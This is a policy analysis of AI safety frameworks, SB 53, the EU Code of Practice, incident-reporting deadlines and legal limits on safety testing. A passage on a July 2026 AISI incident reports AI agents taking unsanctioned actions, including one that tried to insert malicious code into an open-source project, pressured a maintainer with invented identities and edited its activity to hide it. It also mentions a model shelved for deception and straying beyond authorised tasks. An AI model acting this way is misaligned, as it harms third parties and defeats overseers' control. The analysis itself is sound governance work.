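OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its own approach to severe risks and defines two levels: "High", for a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical", for one that could open new routes. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, for SB 53 and the Code. It has three tiers each for hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards.

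This second framework appears to fall short of Measure 4.1. The Code requires measurable tiers for manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and publishes no tiers for it. The document is a public summary, so the full version that OpenAI must send to the AI Office may contain them.

The other gap concerns hacking. The top tier describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, which closely matches the Preparedness Framework's description of Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, would reach Critical. Forlini reported that OpenAI then designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical and released it in early September. If the model is also in the top tier, OpenAI's models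 have reached every hacking tier, and the company needs to define a fourth.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", and its September 2025 version added one for harmful manipulation. When a model reaches a level for misuse, the company makes it generally available only after an internal governance body approves the case for its safety.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI's legal framework | Google DeepMind |
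|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Hacking, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | Hacking, weapons, manipulation, automated research, misalignment |
| Promise to hold back | In two situations that depend on competitors | If remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | Until the governance body approves |
| Response to rivals | May justify going ahead by marginal risk | No clause | Earlier version made adoption partly dependent on other developers |

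### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's policy used to be firmer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

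Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. The company now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises only the first. It argued that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

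Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, but only for models that cross the automated-research threshold. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. Neither promise covers a race against a careless rival that is close behind, when competitive pressure is greatest. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

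Critics don't accept the change. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the organisers also cited the February decision. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would set a company back, so a company that drops the promise because rivals may not pause gives it up when it is most needed.

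Both sides have a point, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose four companies offer models that would help an attacker equally well. If at least one of these models is available, the chance of a catastrophe this year is 2 percent, and if none is, it is zero. When one company withdraws its model m, attackers use another, so its marginal risk is

R(A ∪ {m}) − R(A) = 2% − 2% = 0.

Each company can make this calculation correctly and carry on, even though together they have created the entire 2 percent. Anthropic is right that one company's pause might achieve nothing in such a case. But every company can use the same excuse, including the one that released its model first. The calculation is a better argument for a limit that binds all four companies than for letting each of them proceed.

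Real models are rarely such close substitutes. An attacker may prefer the more capable or convenient one, and a pause can put pressure on rivals or give a government time to act. Each time Anthropic uses this argument, it therefore needs evidence about the particular rival and danger.

The policy requires some of that evidence. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because the industry's risk is already high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, and the steps it took to encourage regulation. If the decision relies heavily on the marginal-risk argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the industry's total risk.

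Anthropic's threshold for new weapons also limits the argument, because it compares the help a model gives with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI uses tools from 2021 as the baseline for its middle weapons tier. Because these baselines are fixed, a rival's new release can't push a model back below a threshold, though it can change what the company decides to do about a model that has crossed one.

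### A rival releases a dangerous model

Suppose a company, Cedar, has a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Cedar's framework requires a filter that blocks dangerous questions, but the filter also blocks many questions from legitimate biologists, who are good customers. On Friday a rival releases an equally capable model without a filter. Cedar's internal policy allows it to relax safeguards when its model adds little risk beyond that of models already available, and its managers want to release the model unfiltered on Monday.

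OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has contained a real version of such a clause since April 2025. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would also consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. To adjust its requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Under those conditions, Cedar couldn't drop its filter entirely, because its safeguards would then be no more protective than its rival's.

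California's law gives Cedar more freedom. If Cedar's published framework already contains the clause, Cedar complies by using it as written. If the clause is only in the internal policy, releasing the model unfiltered would break the framework. But Cedar can amend the framework first, and it then has 30 days to publish a material change with a justification. It could apparently adopt the change on Sunday, release the model on Monday, and publish the change and its justification nearly a month later. The law still bans misleading statements about compliance, so Cedar couldn't keep telling customers that it follows the old version.

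Anthropic holds itself to more than that by promising to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, after its board approves it. OpenAI's legal framework adopts the 30-day limit, and the company's lawyers oversee changes. Material changes go to the oversight bodies of two boards, but the framework doesn't mention a vote.

The Code is stricter in substance. Cedar may proceed only if the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. Its lawyers could make a serious argument that this phrase means the risk the model adds, which would exclude a danger the rival has already created. But the Code's tiers measure what the model can do, and that hasn't changed since Thursday. The Code also includes an exemption based on other companies' models for the security of weights, but not in Commitment 4. It lists market analysis of other models as useful information,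 so Cedar can take the rival into account when it estimates the risk, but doing so doesn't make an unacceptable risk acceptable.

Cedar could try to amend its framework for the EU as well. Besides logging the change, it would have to send the AI Office the unredacted version within five business days and show that the weaker framework was still "at least state-of-the-art". A signatory must also confirm its framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market. It is unclear from the text whether that deadline applies to amendments. If it does, Cedar cannot release the model on Monday.

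| Source | May Cedar release without the filter on Monday? |
|---|---|
| Cedar's internal policy | Yes, if its model adds little marginal risk |
| A policy with OpenAI's conditions | No, unless other safeguards keep it more protective than the rival |
| SB 53 | Yes, if the framework allows it or Cedar amends the framework first |
| The Code | Only if the unfiltered model's own risks are acceptable |

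Cedar has no direct conflict, because its policy permits the release but doesn't require it. It can comply everywhere by keeping the filter. It could also offer the filtered model to everyone and give verified biologists fuller access, which would keep some of the customers it fears losing. Removing the filter only for Americans may technically satisfy both sets of rules, but a weapon made with an American account could still kill people in Europe.

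### A model OpenAI held back

Companies sometimes withhold a model even when no clear rule requires it. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to its safety chief Saachi Jain, the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Reuters ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", September 2026).

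The decision weakens the claim that competitive pressure always overrides safety, since OpenAI gave up a launch in a fast-moving market. But the standards it cited are hard to find in its published frameworks. The Preparedness Framework focuses mainly on dangerous capabilities, and most of the loss-of-control tiers in the legal framework are "exploratory". OpenAI seems to have applied a stricter standard than the public could have held it to. Another management team could have released the model and argued that it had followed both documents.

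If OpenAI wants credit for the decision, it should publish the alignment standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, so that outsiders can check whether the next model meets it.

### Complaints that a company broke its own rules

The first public complaint under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

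OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. OpenAI may have intended this meaning when it wrote the framework, but a company that interprets ambiguous wording at the moment of release will tend to choose the reading that allows the release. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a similar rule for safety frameworks would encourage companies to write them more clearly.

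The Midas Project's second complaint, in September, concerned the new legal framework. Forlini reported that OpenAI hadn't published a risk tier in any category for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The group also accused OpenAI of failing to publish the required assessment for loss of control, a risk the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover. OpenAI answered that it was confident it complied with the law and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

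The complaint about tiers is weaker than the one about loss of control. OpenAI promises in its framework to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which leaves it discretion, and it doesn't plainly promise to publish each result. On loss of control, SB 53 requires a developer to summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control. If OpenAI assessed that risk, it had to publish a summary, and if it didn't, it seems to have broken its framework. Its best defence would be that the alignment tests it has published are that assessment, even though it didn't call them one.

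The possible fines are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, so three violations would cost at most $3 million. That is 0.6 percent of yearly revenue for a company just large enough for the law's main duties to apply.

California has since sued OpenAI, though on a different legal basis. In August, the state's justice department began investigating the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, and at the end of September it served a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 15 November, as the Attorney General announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

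The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain its models. It also alleges that the company misled customers and the public about those safeguards. No court has ruled on these allegations. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53.

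If the state can use ordinary business law against misleading safety claims, any developer can be liable for a misleading promise, even one in a "voluntary" document. Both of OpenAI's frameworks could then have legal consequences, and so could a confident safety claim in a blog post.

### Whether binding promises leads companies to promise less

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises. There is some evidence so far that companies have done this, but competition explains part of the change.

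OpenAI's two frameworks are the best evidence for the worry. In February the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the binding text. In May OpenAI published a separate document to meet "baseline legal requirements" and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise calls its main policy voluntary and describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". Both companies have legitimate reasons to separate the documents, since a statute's definitions may suit lawyers better than engineers. But readers can't assume that a company's most ambitious safety promises are the ones California can enforce under SB 53.

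The timing is partly evidence against this. OpenAI adopted its clause about rivals in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, but it gave competition as the reason, and its argument would be the same if SB 53 didn't exist.

Legal duties have also broadened some promises. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the framework it wrote to comply with the law includes harmful manipulation because the Code requires signatories to assess it, though there are no firm limits. Vagueness was also a problem before the law. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, argued that the framework specified too little about how sure OpenAI had to be of its safeguards to amount to much of a commitment.

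It is also hard to tell whether companies are keeping the promises that remain. Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at an August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Later that month, OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill, asked for the law to go further. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought the request might also hinder competitors.

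A legal minimum would discourage vague promises better than larger fines would. If a law only punishes broken promises, a company is safest if it promises little. If the law also specifies what every framework must contain, as the Code does with measurable tiers and a safety margin, a company can't reduce its liability by leaving those parts out. California could require a measurable stopping point for each catastrophic risk without choosing the number itself. It could also require companies to publish any weaker limit before they release a model under it, so that Cedar would have to defend its decision while people could still object.

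## One incident under several reporting deadlines

A safety framework mostly governs what a developer does before anything goes wrong. After an incident, the developer has to tell the authorities, and may have to report the same incident to several of them within days.

The reporting deadlines differ only in strictness, but the definitions of a reportable incident are harder to deal with because they only partly overlap. The Code requires signatories to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt, while the three American state laws count the theft only if it leads to death or injury. Those laws also cover a kind of deception by a model that the Code doesn't list.

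### Who must receive a report, and how soon

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| | | 5 days: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | |
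| | | 10 days: a death | |
| | | 15 days: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | |
| California | The company discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | The company determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
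| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | The company has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| All three states, if life is in imminent danger | The company discovers the danger | 24 hours | An authority that can act, such as the police |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The company becomes aware of a severe incident or an actively exploited flaw | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA |
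| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The company becomes aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours, where feasible | Data protection authority |

The last two laws apply only to some incidents. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products that contain software, which can include an AI company's desktop app. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The GDPR requires a report when an incident exposes personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

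The starting points matter as much as the time allowed. If rule i starts its clock at time s_i and allows a period d_i, the first deadline is

min(s_i + d_i),

taken over the rules that apply. A 72-hour rule can therefore fall due after a five-day rule if its clock starts later.

The deadlines also start at different levels of certainty. New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts its deadline at a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. California's deadline starts on "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to argue that the company was still investigating. The Code's deadlines apply even if the company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. They allow for exceptional circumstances but apparently include weekends, since other parts of the Code specify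 business days and these deadlines don't.

### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
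4. a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same four.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* uses the term "serious incident", which the AI Act defines by a list of harms: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The list doesn't include cybersecurity breaches, and the Act's definitions prevail under the Code's glossary. A company's lawyers could therefore argue that a theft of model weights that has harmed nobody isn't a serious incident. But Measure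 9.3 gives the theft of weights its own five-day deadline, which would have little purpose if the theft counted only after some other harm. A signatory would be unwise to rely on the lawyers' argument and leave the theft unreported.

| Event | The Code | The three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights and nobody is hurt | Report in 5 days | No report |
| One person dies after following a chatbot's medical advice | Report in 10 days | No report |
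| An AI agent wipes €20 million of a customer's data | Report in 15 days | No report |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but causes no harm | Not on the list of deadlines | Report |

The Code covers more of these events than the states do, but its list omits some that they cover. A company that trained its staff only on the European list could miss a report it owes in California.

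California's whistleblower law, which FindLaw reproduces, has a second, wider definition that includes a theft of weights that leads only to damaged or lost property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't change what the company has to report.

### A theft discovered on a Monday

Suppose a large American developer called Elm has signed the Code and sells a desktop app in Europe. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its security team discovers that an intruder copied the weights of its best model over the weekend. The intruder also took the names and chats of 3,000 European users, and a secret key Elm uses to prove that updates to its app are genuine. Nobody has been hurt.

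| Deadline | Report | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | Early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act | That an incident happened, and whether Elm suspects a crime |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Fuller notice under the Cyber Resilience Act | The nature of the incident, a first assessment, and what Elm and its users can do |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Data breach notice under the GDPR | Roughly how many people and records, the likely consequences, and Elm's response |
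| Saturday 6 March | Initial report under the Code | Dates, harm, chain of events, the model and its involvement, Elm's response, and any advice to the authorities |
| None | California, New York, Illinois | Nothing is due, because the theft has injured nobody |

The Tuesday deadline exists only because of the stolen key, which could let the intruder send users a malicious update. One of the Thursday deadlines has the same cause, and the other depends on the chats. If the intruder had taken only the weights, Elm's first deadline would be Saturday.

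Elm might lose billions of dollars in market value that week, but the loss wouldn't count toward New York's billion-dollar threshold for catastrophic damage, because the RAISE Act excludes lost equity value.

Under the Code, Elm then has to update the AI Office at least every four weeks, so if it files on Saturday 6 March, the next report is due by 3 April. A final report is due within 60 days after Elm resolves the incident, and has to include the root cause, any safeguards that failed and any related patterns, such as data on near misses. Elm can't recover every copy of the weights, but it could resolve the incident while the thief still has the model. Under the glossary's definition, an incident is resolved once the company has repaired the harm, if possible, and has assessed and mitigated the systemic risks.

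### If the stolen model later hurts someone

At 2 p.m. on Wednesday 17 March, investigators tell Elm that criminals used the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, injuring two patients. The theft now fits the states' first category.

Elm has to get its reports to New York and Illinois by 2 p.m. on Saturday 20 March. California's report is due on Thursday 1 April, if the law is given its natural reading that Elm couldn't discover a critical safety incident before one existed. If the 15 days had started with the theft, they would have run out on 16 March, a day before Elm heard about the injuries. If the attackers still threaten patients' lives, Elm also has until 2 p.m. on Thursday 18 March to alert an authority that can intervene.

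The state reports are short. They require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain description. The forms also include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model.

The attack on the hospital is also a new incident under the Code. As a cyberattack, it requires a report by Monday 22 March, or by Friday 19 March if it has seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital. For the injuries alone, the Code would have required a report within 15 days, and only if they were serious. The states' category doesn't require a serious injury, so even a minor one makes the theft reportable there.

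Elm should draft its state reports in the first week of March, even though it may never have to send them. If it waits for an injury, it will have 72 hours to write them in the middle of an emergency.

### A near miss in July 2026

In one real case, a lot went wrong without triggering any of these deadlines. On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving a system used to test models' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 of those runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

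In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting real-world harm, though some of the actions had limited effects.

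The classification below is an interpretation of the legal texts, not a ruling by any regulator.

Under the Code, the attempt looks like a *near miss*, which the glossary defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The agent attempted a serious cybersecurity breach, and a person prevented it. The best counterargument is that Measure 9.3 lists "cyberattacks" among such breaches, and a failed attack is still an attack. But the Measure applies when a model's involvement *led to* a breach, and here the malicious code never entered the project. On that reading, Anthropic didn't owe the AI Office a five-day report, although a cautious company might have sent one.

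The attempt also falls outside California's four categories. Nobody stole weights, nobody was injured, and the damage was far short of a catastrophe. The fourth category comes closest because the agent was plainly deceptive, but it deceived a software maintainer rather than its developer, Anthropic. If the same model had hidden its activity from Anthropic's monitors during ordinary work, California might have required a report even without harm. New York's and Illinois's laws weren't yet in force, and their identical definitions would have led to the same result.

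AISI wrote that it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It seems wrong that no mandatory reporting requirement covers such an event. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, and published its findings, but a company in the same position could have stayed silent.

The Code requires signatories to consider near misses when they identify risks, and to reassess their safety frameworks if a near miss is likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable. But the regulator may not learn of a near miss until it reads a later report. Aviation has a better arrangement. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report close calls confidentially to a programme run by NASA, which doesn't punish anyone. AI regulators could set up a similar programme without changing any of the reporting deadlines.

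### Fast reports and accurate reports

The earliest deadline determines when a company has to start reporting, but not what each report should contain. Elm can't use its 24-hour warning as the report to every authority, because the AI Office requires seven kinds of information that the warning doesn't contain. If Elm sends every authority the longest report, it gives some of them confidential details they didn't ask for.

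Speed and accuracy conflict in incident reporting. AISI's first clue was data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. A report written then might have described a data theft, when the real problem was an agent attacking a software project. AISI found the malicious code quickly but took days to review all the runs. When it published its account, it still couldn't say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test. In October, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) added that, in replays, telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often.

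Under the Code, a company that lacks some of the required information says so in its report. The three states let a company file an amended report when it learns more. A company therefore has no good reason to guess, or to delay a report until the investigation is finished.

A mistake in one report can also cause trouble elsewhere, because agencies can share the reports. In California, the Attorney General or the emergency office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to the text of the law at CounselStack. Illinois has a similar rule. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for each later one. All three states exempt the reports from public-records requests,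 which keeps journalists from getting them that way but doesn't protect a company from prosecutors.

Suppose Elm tells the data protection authority on Thursday that the intruder took only chats, then tells the AI Office on Saturday that the intruder also took the weights. Both statements may be honest, but together they look like concealment. A report isn't an admission of wrongdoing under the Code's recitals, but an American court doesn't have to follow them. The states' bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could also apply if Elm was careless.

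Elm's best protection is to keep a single dated log of the facts and write every report from it. The log should separate what the company has confirmed, what it suspects and what it doesn't know. One person should check each report against the log before it goes out. When a fact changes, Elm should correct every report that relied on it, even where an amendment is optional.

### Keeping incident records for five years

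Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep their incident records for at least five years from the date of the incident or the date of the record, whichever is later. But the GDPR allows a company to hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and to keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. Elm's record of the theft includes chats from 3,000 people, some of whom will want them deleted.

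These duties don't directly conflict, because the Code's retention duty gives way to data protection law. The five-year rule applies "without prejudice to Union law applicable to such information", so if the GDPR requires Elm to delete something sooner, Elm deletes it. Under Measure 9.2, a company also redacts the reports themselves as far as other EU law requires.

The order doesn't mean Elm should delete the whole file when a user asks. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, and it requires companies to document their data breaches. Investigating a theft, meeting legal duties and defending a lawsuit can also be good reasons to keep some personal data. But Elm probably can't justify keeping every chat by citing the Code's five-year period alone, because signing the Code is voluntary and the period isn't in the AI Act. Elm has to explain why it needs each kind of data.

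Elm can divide the file. It keeps the server logs, the chain of events, its decisions and the number of people affected for the full five years, removing personal details it doesn't need. It deletes the chats once it has identified and notified everyone it needs to, except for any that help explain how the intruder got in. In those, it replaces the names with codes and stores the key separately. The coded chats are still personal data because Elm could reverse the coding, so it should set a date to review whether it still needs them.

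### The EU's proposed single entry point

According to CENTR's *EU policy update November 2025* (2025), the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports on 19 November 2025, as a portal that ENISA would build and run. The EU has not adopted the proposal. A company would report an incident once, and the portal would pass the information to each authority entitled to it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* calls this "report once, share many".

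The proposal is in a different package from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already law. Member states settled only their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day that talks with the Parliament were still to come (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reported that several governments objected that a central portal would be complex and could endanger national security. The security concern is reasonable, since a portal holding every company's unrepaired weaknesses would be an attractive target. Under a compromise supported by more than a dozen countries, ENISA would set up an information point instead.

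The portal might not have helped Elm much anyway. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's association, asked lawmakers to extend the portal to the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Without the extension to the AI Act, Elm would still have to report separately to the AI Office, and a European portal would not cover reports to American states.

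France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden made a more basic objection in their comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026). They argued that a single portal doesn't fix the differences between the reporting rules, and that the EU should harmonise the rules themselves. For AI incidents, they are right. A portal would save Elm some retyping, but Elm would still have to work out which definitions the theft meets and when each deadline began to run.

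## Safety tests that criminal or secrecy law restricts

Developers can commit a crime by testing their models for either of two dangers. If they check whether an image model will produce child sexual abuse material, they may create that material, which is illegal almost everywhere. Checking whether a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon may require information that American law keeps secret.

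Neither the AI Act nor the Code requires a developer to run a test that criminal or secrecy law forbids, so these cases fall just short of a direct conflict. The aims of the rules still conflict, because a developer can obey all of them and not know whether its model is dangerous.

### What the Code requires on child abuse imagery

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists child sexual abuse material among the risks a signatory should consider, but not among the four that every signatory must assess (weapons, loss of control, hacking and manipulation). Under Measure 2.1, a signatory analyses the risks its model could pose and decides which risks beyond those four are systemic, so it could decide that child sexual abuse material isn't one of them.

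If a signatory decides that the risk is systemic, Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. The Measure lists testing methods only as examples, so the signatory can choose lawful ones. But the Code's recitals allow a less advanced method only where it conclusively rules out the risk, and no lawful substitute for this test can do that. It is sensible to read "state-of-the-art" as the best test the law allows, since the recitals also describe the Code as complemented by other EU laws.

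Industry guidance has the same gap. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* recommends testing before release and again when a model changes materially, but warns that law and ethics limit what testers can generate.

### American developers' legal exposure

US federal law bans child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated ones that look like photographs of real children. *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, a guide by the law firm Traverse Legal, explains that another federal statute covers obscene images of minors even when no real child exists. Pfefferkorn's *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024) describes constitutional limits on prosecutions under these laws. These limits don't help testers much, because testers can't know in advance whether a model will produce an image that the Constitution protects.

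Good intentions are a weak defence too. The main offences depend on whether a person acted knowingly, and a tester who sets out to see whether a model will make such an image can hardly claim to be surprised by the result. Federal law does have a narrow defence for people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy or report them. It covers possession but not production, and it is too small for a serious test. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than once in 100 attempts, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure, since

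0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

A model that fails once in 100 attempts would produce about three illegal images in 300 attempts, which is too many for the defence to apply.

Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford University, said in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that red-teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders do not. Some states have tried to help red-teamers. Arkansas, for example, exempts adversarial testing from its law against possessing child sexual abuse material, but the exemption doesn't protect testers from federal prosecution.

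Pfefferkorn therefore wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor that protects testers from prosecution. Newser reports that Pfefferkorn repeated the call after the scandal over sexual images from xAI's chatbot Grok, and compared the safe harbor with the Justice Department's 2022 decision to protect good-faith security researchers. That decision is an imperfect model because it only changed the department's charging policy, which a later administration could reverse. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks state legislatures for a good-faith safe harbor, but state laws alone would leave testers with the same problem as in Arkansas.

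A safe harbor based on good faith also has a serious drawback, since an offender could collect abuse images and claim to be testing a model. Requiring testers to get permission first would largely prevent this.

### Britain's authorised testers

Britain has chosen to authorise safety testers in advance. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (12 November 2025) explained that developers couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked, because testing was illegal or legally risky. Parliament has since let ministers create a defence for authorised testers, in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

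That power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it doesn't by itself permit anyone to test. Two more steps have to follow:

1. A minister writes regulations that set out the defence, and both Houses of Parliament approve them.
2. The minister authorises particular organisations. The regulations can let the minister attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission, and can make it an offence, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions.

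The old law applies to an organisation until it is authorised. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, is one of the bodies the government had in mind. In its *IWF Response to DSIT Consultation* (May 2026), the charity reported finding chatbot pages that displayed images of confirmed victims. It couldn't check whether the chatbots had generated them because testing was beyond its legal remit.

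Ministers can extend the planned defence beyond child abuse images to cover extreme pornography, sexual images of adults made without their consent, and a new offence of making or adapting an AI tool to create child abuse images. That offence was not yet in force as of August 2026. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), an official factsheet, says the offence is aimed at offenders and won't criminalise AI developers. But the offence's wording might cover a tester who retrains a model to see whether its safeguards survive. Without authorisation, that tester would have to prove in court that their purpose was to prevent or investigate crime.

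British law will permit these tests but not require them. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) argues that testing should be mandatory before a product goes on sale. The charity found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. The case for requiring tests is strong, but the requirement should wait until there are enough authorised testers. Otherwise, companies would have a duty to run tests that the law bans them from running.

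### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

Nudification apps turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude ones. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, three new provisions on nudification and child sexual abuse material became applicable on 2 December 2026 under Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists banned practices. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) summarised the deal that lawmakers reached in May. The deal bans selling systems made to create such images, selling systems without reasonable safety measures against this use, and using systems to create the images.

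The second part matters most to ordinary developers, because a company that sells a general image generator can break the ban without wanting anyone to misuse it. Violations of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

Britain's own law against nudification tools, in force since 29 June, is narrower. It applies to people who make or supply something that a reasonable person would consider intended for creating intimate images. They have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without consent.

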